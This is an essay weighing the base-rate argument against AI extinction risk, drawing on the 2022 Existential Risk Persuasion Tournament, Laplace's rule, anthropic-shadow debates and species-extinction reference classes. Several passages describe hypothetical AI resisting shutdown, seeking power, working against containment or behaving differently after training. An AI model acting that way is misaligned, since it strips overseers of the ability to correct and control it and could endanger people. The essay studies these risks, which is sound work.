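# The base-rate argument against AI extinction risk and the reply that AI is unprecedented

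## The 2022 tournament and what its forecasters argued

The base-rate argument against AI extinction risk is that people have invented a great many technologies and none has wiped out humanity, so the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will do so looks very small. Critics reply that this record is a poor guide to a technology that could act on its own and outthink its makers. The dispute became clearer in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. Forecasters with strong track records gave a much lower risk of extinction by AI than AI specialists did, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

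### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind, called the reference class. Taking the outside view means forecasting from this record, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the features of the case itself and the causes at work in it. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) set out this distinction to explain why plans tend to be too optimistic. They argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

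The best-known example is a textbook for a school course on judgment and decision making, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write in the 1970s. After about a year, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the members privately estimated how much longer they would need, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. They were taking the inside view, relying on their outline and how long the first chapters had taken. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate, which was close to everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

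Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke but defends the method on general grounds. It shows roughly where the answer lies, provided the forecaster has picked a suitable reference class. The base rate is only a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts for the particulars of the case. Fox, for example, thought the team slightly weaker than the others, so its prospects were slightly worse than the record suggested. The suitable reference class is fairly obvious for a textbook, but people disagree about what it is for AI.

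### How the tournament worked

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, according to the institute's full report. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on them, helped to lead the project. The organisers recruited the domain experts for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI or nuclear war. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, reverses the two counts, but it also lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.

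The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, which the organisers next merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's written case before its members settled on final forecasts. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the institute had asked for explanations good enough to change other people's views in the right direction, and it offered prizes for them.

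An ordinary tournament rewards forecasters whose predictions turn out to be right. This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because the outcome is decades away and nobody would be left to reward if extinction happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discussed this problem of slow feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, shortly before the tournament. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes bonus payments for people who did well at this and also wrote persuasive rationales.

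The hope is that people who can predict the judgment of other careful forecasters are also better at predicting events. Some evidence suggests this holds for short-range questions, but there is very little evidence about long-range ones.

### The forecasts

Extinction, in the XPT's definition, meant human extinction or a fall in world population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives these medians for AI as the cause:

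| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, 200 times lower than the experts' estimate. For extinction by 2100, the estimates are roughly 1 in 260 and 1 in 33, about an eightfold gap. Readers may also see the figures 1% and 6%, which are the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction from all causes. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gives these as the figures for AI.

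The superforecasters' estimate for AI was low, but it was the highest they gave for any single cause of extinction. Their median for nuclear weapons by 2100 was 0.074%, about a fifth of the figure for AI, and for causes that do not involve people, such as asteroids, it was 0.0043%. (For catastrophe, they ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%.) The extinction ranking is hard to derive from the historical record alone, since neither nuclear weapons nor AI has caused human extinction, so something about AI itself must have raised the superforecasters' estimate.

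In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was only 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction by AI in the same people's tournament forecasts. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The survey question did not specify AI as the cause, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but it suggests that the superforecasters' tournament estimate was low partly because many of them doubted such systems would come soon.

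People who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. Hadshar is cautious about treating this as a sign of accuracy. Superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

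Another reason not to rely on the exact size of such small numbers is that they can depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement, expected a weaker effect among people used to thinking in probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

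### What the teams wrote about AI

Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and Hadshar quotes these rationales by team number. Team 339 called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". Team 344 pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, twice the threshold. Team 343 compared remote villagers to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because neither threatens it. Team 336 expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to intervene while a hostile AI was still trying to take control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories.

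Forecasters also gave other reasons for a low figure. Some thought that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would not lead to general intelligence, which would need a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. Others expected governments to regulate AI once it looked dangerous, and militaries to keep it away from nuclear weapons.

Members with higher estimates answered much of this. The point about logistics assumes known weapons, and some members of Team 338 replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. It might also kill people without hunting them down, for instance by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Team 341's AI expert argued that a system seeking to maximise its reward would try to stop people from switching it off. A forecaster in Team 344 thought recent language and image models had already done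 things that most researchers ten years earlier would have called very unlikely by 2022.

Nearly all of these, on both sides, are inside-view arguments about what an AI could do, what it would want and how people would respond. The phrase "base rate" appears in the quoted remarks of just two teams. Team 341 reported that some members thought the logistics of killing nearly everyone made it very improbable "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", and it made a similar remark about killing 10 percent of humanity. It did not say which past cases it was counting. Team 339 also argued for a low estimate, but it thought there was no base rate to use. It wrote that forecasters tend to underrate defence in "highly uncertain scenarios without a base rate".

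Some teams did apply the outside view to the question of when advanced AI would arrive. Teams 336, 337 and 340 all cited the poor record of predictions about AI, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, which had repeatedly overestimated progress. Their reference class was forecasts of imminent machine intelligence. That class supports a late arrival date, but it has no bearing on what would happen if the machines did arrive.

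The sentence "no technology has ever caused human extinction" is mostly later shorthand. None of the rationales that Hadshar quotes contains it. Those quotes are extracts from much longer discussions, so some forecaster may well have said it, but it does not describe the case that the teams chiefly made. The closest statement comes from outside the tournament. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Steinhardt observes that people have developed many technologies and that none has caused a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. Steinhardt infers only that being a new technology is not enough to put something far above the historical rate, and goes on to argue that AI shares worrying features with things that did cause catastrophes.

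Steinhardt also says that most competitive forecasters start from historical reference classes. If the superforecasters did so here, a base rate may have set their starting point even where their written reasons dealt with islands and supply chains. The medians give this reading some support, because most of the disagreement was about whether AI would do enormous harm at all. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was eight times as high. If the groups had disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to find the last survivors, their medians should have been close on catastrophe and far apart on extinction.

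### Why so few minds changed

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, although participants were offered money for persuading others. In May 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, the institute asked a few of the forecasters again, and most still did not want to revise their forecasts.

Some participants attributed this to the quality of the debate. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who expected more from AI than most of the others did, wrote an account that a reader quotes under Hadshar's summary. McCluskey wrote that the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months but produced little after the first couple of weeks. The organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and asked each person to attend to at least 15, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few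 cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. McCluskey saw little sign that either the superforecasters or the experts knew much about the subject, and suspected that many of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

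Commenters on the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "The Extinction Tournament" were harsher. One, who thought the organisers had no good reason to count them as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion and that one member believed extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A participant sceptical of AI risk agreed with McCluskey that the exchange was shallow but faulted the other camp. In this person's experience, most of the forecasters worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

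Participants who commented on the institute's announcement also complained about the format, describing slow comment threads among mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, against 19 percent of the superforecasters, and wondered whether those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. From the start, the expert sample also leaned toward effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

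These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, and at least one other participant remembered good discussions in the later stages. A handful of absurd answers would also barely change a median. The complaints help more to explain the failure to persuade, since an argument that nobody reads closely cannot change many minds. Karger doubts that more effort would have helped. He told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in a 2023 follow-up study also converged very little, after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question.

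Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest instead that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they will not face an embarrassing result for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The overestimate does look like a bias, but the extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence of one, because an unbiased person who expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet would make the same pattern of forecasts.

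## What a record of zero extinctions can show

Few of the tournament's teams wrote out the base-rate argument in full. As premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. No past technology has caused human extinction.
2. Advanced AI is one more draw from the same class.
3. So the chance that AI will cause extinction is very low, unless strong specific evidence raises it.

### The two premises

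Premise 1 is true, but the record behind it is thinner than it seems. It covers only our own species, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. The premise also counts unresolved cases such as nuclear weapons, which have not killed everyone in the eight decades since 1945 but still might.

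A count of zero extinctions also leaves out near misses. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction in that year alone would have been at least 1 in 3,000 on Kennedy's odds.

Premise 2 assumes that any differences between the cases, such as those between AI and the printing press, don't affect how likely each is to cause extinction. The cases are then like tosses of one coin with an unknown bias. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes such a model for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, in which every year has the same unknown chance of success. Critics reject the premise for AI because AI could act on its own. Even if they are wrong, the argument still requires a method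 for turning a count of zero into a probability.

### From zero cases to a probability

An event that has never happened can still be fairly likely. If ten technologies had each carried a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have come through all ten about a third of the time. A record of a thousand technologies would be much more informative, because if each had carried even a 1 percent chance, the odds of surviving them all would have been only about 1 in 23,000.

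For a record like this, with *n* cases and no occurrence of the event, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the event will happen in the next case. The forecaster first treats every value of the unknown chance *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The probability of *n* cases without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is higher when *p* is smaller, so each such case shifts belief toward low values. The result, 1/(*n* + 2), is the average of *p* under the updated beliefs.

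The rule also extends to several future cases. The chance of getting through the next case without an event is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance of then getting through the one after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels most of the terms and gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance of getting through the next *m* cases. The chance of at least one event in those cases is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

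Here are four ways to apply this to extinction. The two counts of technologies are only illustrative, since no agreed list exists.

| Cases counted | Clean cases so far | Cases ahead | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Technologies powerful enough to matter | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| Years from 1946 to 2022 | 77 | 78 (to 2100) | 50% |
| Years of human existence | 300,000 | 78 (to 2100) | 0.026% |

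The record in the second row is short because, as *Extinction of the human species* notes, weapons as powerful as nuclear bombs became possible only in the last century. The first two rows concern a single new technology, while the last two give the chance of extinction from any cause. All four estimates are based on humanity's survival so far, but the highest is almost 2,000 times the lowest.

The 50 percent figure comes mostly from the rule's crude starting assumption, or prior, which hardly anyone would accept if they saw what it implied. With no history, the formula gives *m*/(*m* + 1), so the yearly version begins with a 99 percent chance of extinction within 78 years. Seventy-seven years without extinction bring that down to 50 percent. The version that counts technologies gives the first one an even chance of killing everyone, and it gives humanity 1 chance in 11 of surviving the first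 ten.

The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single case and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten separate years and gets about 48 percent. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit: after *T* years without the event, its chance in the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*).

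For the period since 1946, this formula still gives 50 percent. It removes the inconsistency but keeps an assumption equivalent to having already seen the event once. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the result will be poor when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, which closely describes the case of extinction since 1946.

Under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, the formula in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* roughly halves the figures for technologies, to 0.05 percent after 1,000 cases and 4.5 percent after ten. Epoch AI describes a more flexible approach, in which the forecaster chooses the chance of extinction in the first case. If that chance is *f*, the chance in the next case after *n* cases without an extinction is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*). Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule.

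Suppose one forecaster starts with an estimate of 5 percent and another with 0.01 percent. After ten cases without an extinction, the first estimate falls to 3.3 percent and the second barely changes. After 1,000 such cases, the first falls to 0.1 percent and the second to 0.009 percent. A long record of relevant cases can therefore refute a high starting estimate, but a record of ten changes neither estimate much.

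In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) faced the same difficulty in estimating when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Davidson found severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to that question and used past technological developments to choose better inputs. The central estimate was about an 8 percent chance by 2036, but other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

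The starting figure also determines how strong the "strong specific evidence" in the conclusion has to be. To get from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, a forecaster needs evidence about 110 times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A forecaster who starts at 8 percent needs evidence only about 1.3 times as likely. Two forecasters who start from different figures can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether those facts overcome the base rate.

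None of these formulas ever gives zero, but seven of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 in the tournament's data are exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. No finite record can support that figure, because a chance of one in a billion per technology would almost certainly have produced the same record of zero extinctions. A forecaster who truly holds a probability of zero also cannot revise it in response to new evidence, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the earlier probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. Some of the seven forecasters may have meant only that the risk was too small to be worth typing out. Their entries barely affect the median, but a single zero makes the geometric mean, another common way of combining forecasts, zero.

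### Histories with nobody left to record them

Nobody could observe a history that contained human extinction, so people will find a record of zero extinctions however dangerous the past was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes estimates of extinction risk based on history too low. They call the part of the past that observers cannot see the "anthropic shadow".

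Their example is a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 20 possible histories, ten contain no eruption and ten contain one, and humans survive in only one of those ten. People exist at the end of 11 histories, only one of which includes an eruption. Survivors who estimated the rate from their own past would tend to get about 9 percent, when the true figure, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

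The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They write mainly about natural hazards but also apply the point to one technology, the particle collider. Physicists had argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that only people on a planet that had survived could make this argument.

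*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the ages of planets to estimate the risk of such a catastrophe without relying on the Earth's survival as evidence. No comparable evidence exists for the risk from technologies, because nobody has found other civilisations to count.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not easily have had different evidence. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none had a fatal heart attack before 100, because the researcher picked them for having lived that long. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence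 for the diet.

To work out which case resembles ours, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on anything that happens on Earth. Jill learns that Earth has gone through a great many generations without a fatal eruption. She should obviously conclude that fatal eruptions are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that it rarely lands heads. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. He differs from Jill only in knowing that he is Jack and not Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

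Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it only shows how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the true chance. Survivors who want to infer the chance from what they find also have to count their survival as evidence, since a long survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare. This lowers the estimate by as much as the shadow raises it. With a long enough record, the observed rate is therefore a good guide to the true one.

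*Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the ordinary estimate, though its author acknowledges a high chance of having missed something. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar conclusion from a case about nuclear war. It assumes that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. A person starts out thinking two worlds equally likely, one where humanity had a 1 percent chance of surviving the Cold War and one where it had a 90 percent chance. On finding that the Cold War is over, the person should assign a probability of only 1.1 percent to the more dangerous world.

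Thomas's reply is convincing on the main point, although it depends, as the paper acknowledges, on a contested principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Jack and Jill have the same information about the Earth, and it would be odd if only Jill could use it. The record is therefore still evidence despite the survivorship problem, so this objection doesn't defeat the base-rate argument. But the strength of that evidence depends on the record's length and relevance, and the record for powerful technologies is short.

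### The bound on natural extinction

The record is longest for natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They assumed a constant yearly rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, and they conclude that the risk is probably below this level too. Using the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

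Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested these limits for survivorship bias by modelling how long a species needs before it can study its own past. If natural extinctions were frequent, the few species that reached this stage would mostly have reached it quickly and would have a short history, but humans have a long one. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if the ability to do science almost never develops early, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed, so both sides can accept the original limits.

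Evidence other than our own species' survival also suggests that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, and the typical human species lasted hundreds of thousands of years.

The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it does not limit the risk from a new technology. People 100,000 years ago lived with the risk of asteroids and supervolcanoes, and their survival is evidence about those hazards but not about nuclear weapons or AI. The 0.026 percent that Laplace's rule gives for 300,000 years of human existence has the same limitation. It is a reasonable estimate for dangers that people have always faced, but it does not apply to a danger that began in 1945 or has yet to begin.

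Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the base-rate argument. Because natural risks are so low, they conclude that human-made ones are probably greater, and they warn against dismissing the risks of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence. They admit that this judgment is much more speculative than their bound on natural risk.

### The superforecasters' figures beside a base rate

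In the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was about five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and almost ninety times as high as for non-human causes. They seem to have already adjusted for AI's particular features rather than relying only on a count of past extinctions.

The way the estimates grow over time shows this even more clearly. These are the superforecasters' medians for extinction, as Hadshar reports them:

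| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Increase, 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 11 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 74 times |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3,800 times |

When the tournament ended, 2030 was about eight years away and 2100 about 78, so a constant yearly risk would add up to roughly ten times as much by 2100 as by 2030. The superforecasters' figures for non-human causes differ by almost exactly that factor. The figures are also low enough to fit the bound on natural extinction, since even 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to about 0.009 percent by 2100. For these causes, the superforecasters seem to have used a base rate in the ordinary way.

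Their figures for AI rise much more steeply. They put AI as the least likely of the three causes by 2030 and the most likely by 2050. The exact multiple means little, because the forecasters may have written one in a million to mean "almost none". But no constant rate could produce a rise this steep. The forecasters must have expected later systems to be far more dangerous than those of the 2020s, and that expectation comes from the inside view.

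The count of past technologies also cannot settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Under Laplace's rule, about 260 past technologies without an extinction would give the next one a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction, which is the superforecasters' estimate, while about 30 would give the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent. Either count could be fair, depending on how powerful a technology has to be to be included.

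The superforecasters treated AI as important despite their low estimate. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question in the survey after the tournament, which asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

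## The reply that AI is unlike earlier technologies

Critics of the base-rate argument reject its second premise, that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies. They argue that earlier technologies did nothing until people used them. Advanced AI could pursue goals, outperform people at work that brings power, such as science and military strategy, and speed up its own development. If so, the long record of technologies that didn't cause human extinction is poor evidence that AI won't.

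Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which cause passive damage. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be more intelligent than they are.

The reply has a weak form, that the record of past technologies gives little reassurance about AI, and a strong form, that the risk from AI is high. Novelty alone supports only the weak form, because if the record is irrelevant, it gives a forecaster no reason to raise or lower a starting estimate. To support the strong form, a critic of the base-rate argument also has to argue that people will build AI systems unlike earlier technologies, that the systems' goals will conflict with human survival, and that people will fail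 to stop them.

Even the weak form depends on a forecast about what AI will become. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's 2023 follow-up study, which brought together 11 skeptics and 11 participants concerned about AI. Some of the skeptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects similar to the internet's. If that happened, AI would fit the class of past technologies fairly well.

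### Which claim is extraordinary

The two groups argued about base rates directly. Wesley, a concerned participant (all the names are pseudonyms), told a skeptic called Blake that reference classes are less useful here than in most forecasts, so it made more sense to argue from the features of AI itself. Pascal, also concerned, thought base rates were unhelpful if artificial general intelligence could make the economy grow by 15 percent a year. The bluntest version comes from Blake, who summarized the other side's case as being that skeptics are "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines". Wesley wrote, more mildly, that different reference classes suggest different starting points, which should make people doubt any extremely confident one. This amounts to the weak form of the reply.

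Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that people would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

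The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" can't settle the dispute. Calling a claim extraordinary just means giving it a low starting probability, and the skeptics and the concerned group disagree about that probability. The skeptics base their estimate on humanity's long survival, which is evidence only about dangers that people have always faced. The concerned group looks instead at what has happened to other species, though that comparison also has problems.

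The skeptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events. Three skeptics called this their main disagreement with the concerned group. In their view, extinction requires many things to go wrong in turn, and long chains of specific events rarely happen. Many concerned participants thought survival required such a chain. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

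Suppose one forecaster assumes that extinction requires four things to happen, each with an even chance given the ones before. The risk is then about 6 percent. A second forecaster assumes that survival requires three things to happen, again with even chances, and puts the risk at about 88 percent. The estimates differ almost entirely because the first forecaster treats survival as the default and the second treats extinction as the default.

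Carlsmith, whose own argument has six steps, warns of several ways such calculations can mislead. People may underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so that adding steps pushes the answer down. The conclusion may also be true even if one of the steps is false. Merging the steps doesn't solve the problem, since it can hide how many things have to happen. As a partial remedy, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to make the numbers agree. This keeps a forecaster from getting a low or high answer just by choosing which outcome to break into steps.

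### Species that met a more capable one

The concerned group drew on the history of species rather than the history of technologies. They argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and their main example was the loss of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gives figures for this reference class and several others. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after people reached them, between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE. For large and medium-sized mammals together, the figure is 34 percent.

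However, Freitas-Groff knows of no species besides humans that has caused widespread extinctions, so some of the estimates divide the human figure by the number of other species that might count as intelligent. Dividing by the eight species of great ape turns 50 percent into about 6 percent, and dividing by 450 species of primate turns it into 0.1 percent. The class also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place but are not necessarily more intelligent. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect.

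The risk within a given period also depends on how fast AI would act, because the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear. Freitas-Groff gives some weight to the assumption that AI would act no faster than a biological species, in which case the human-based estimates imply almost no risk within 50 years. The remaining weight goes to the assumption that AI's pace depends on how much computation it performs, which would fit the whole human record into those 50 years.

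Estimates within each class get equal weight by default. Freitas-Groff gives less to near-duplicates and sometimes more to those that seem intuitively stronger. These are the results for extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
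| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The species average is 6.7 percent in the summary and 8.2 percent in the detailed section. Using a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, lowers the 6.7 percent figure to 0.5 percent.

The second row is the base-rate argument, using the Jeffreys prior and Freitas-Groff's list of inventions. Counting about nine broad categories of threatening invention gives 5 percent, and counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6 percent.

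Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, followed by other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks. The starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how a forecaster combines the classes, with averages between 0.03 and 4 percent. The tournament's medians for 2100, 0.38 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI experts, both fall in that range. Most of the classes don't support odds of extinction above one half.

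They do suggest that AI is more likely to take control of resources than to kill everyone. People now use about half the world's land, but most mammal species still exist. Freitas-Groff's average estimates for the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control run from about 16 to 26 percent, far above the figures for extinction.

The species comparison is weaker than the megafauna figure suggests, because megafauna are among the worst-hit animals. The projected loss for all mammals over the next century is 16 percent. Blake pointed out that people have never tried to wipe out cockroaches everywhere, which would take enormous effort for little gain. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of AI risk during the study after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

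Intelligence may also matter less than the comparison assumes. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Perhaps only intelligence above some threshold, combined with language and accumulated culture, gives a species that kind of power. If so, dividing the human figure by 450 primate species makes little sense, because the other 449 never reached the threshold. The division, which lowers the megafauna estimate from 50 percent to 0.1 percent, is reasonable if any advantage in intelligence counts.

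The most important difference is that people design, train and select AI systems, while chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. One skeptic expected AI to absorb human values because it learns from human data and builds on earlier systems that did the same. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system could copy human behaviour in training without copying what produces it in people, and then behave differently in a new situation. The history of species can't settle this disagreement, because no other species designed or trained humans. It shows that a more capable species can destroy others unintentionally, which is enough for the weak form of the reply, but the strong form also needs evidence that training will fail.

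### The skeptics' rejoinders

Every technology was new once, so novelty alone does not make AI an exception to the base rate. A new feature matters only if it affects the chance of extinction. The printing press was new in ways that had little to do with killing people, but the atomic bomb was a new way to kill them, so in 1945 a list of harmless earlier inventions would have been poor evidence about its danger. The ability to plan and to resist correction is relevant in the same way, and pointing out that every technology was once new does not answer a reply based on that ability.

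Another rejoinder applies the outside view to the argument for AI risk rather than to AI itself. Stella, summarising the skeptics' case, wrote that the argument has several steps, lacks direct evidence and relies on vague concepts such as intelligence, and that such arguments "are often wrong". Blake said much the same in a call, adding that theories usually don't hold up in reality unless they are firmly grounded in something like mathematics.

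This is a good reason for caution, but Rosenberg and colleagues give no count of such arguments, and some have been right. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect, for example, date from 1896, as Carlsmith mentions in another context, but scientists began to reach a consensus on climate change only in the 1980s. Wesley also denied that the case for AI risk is long or convoluted, arguing that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

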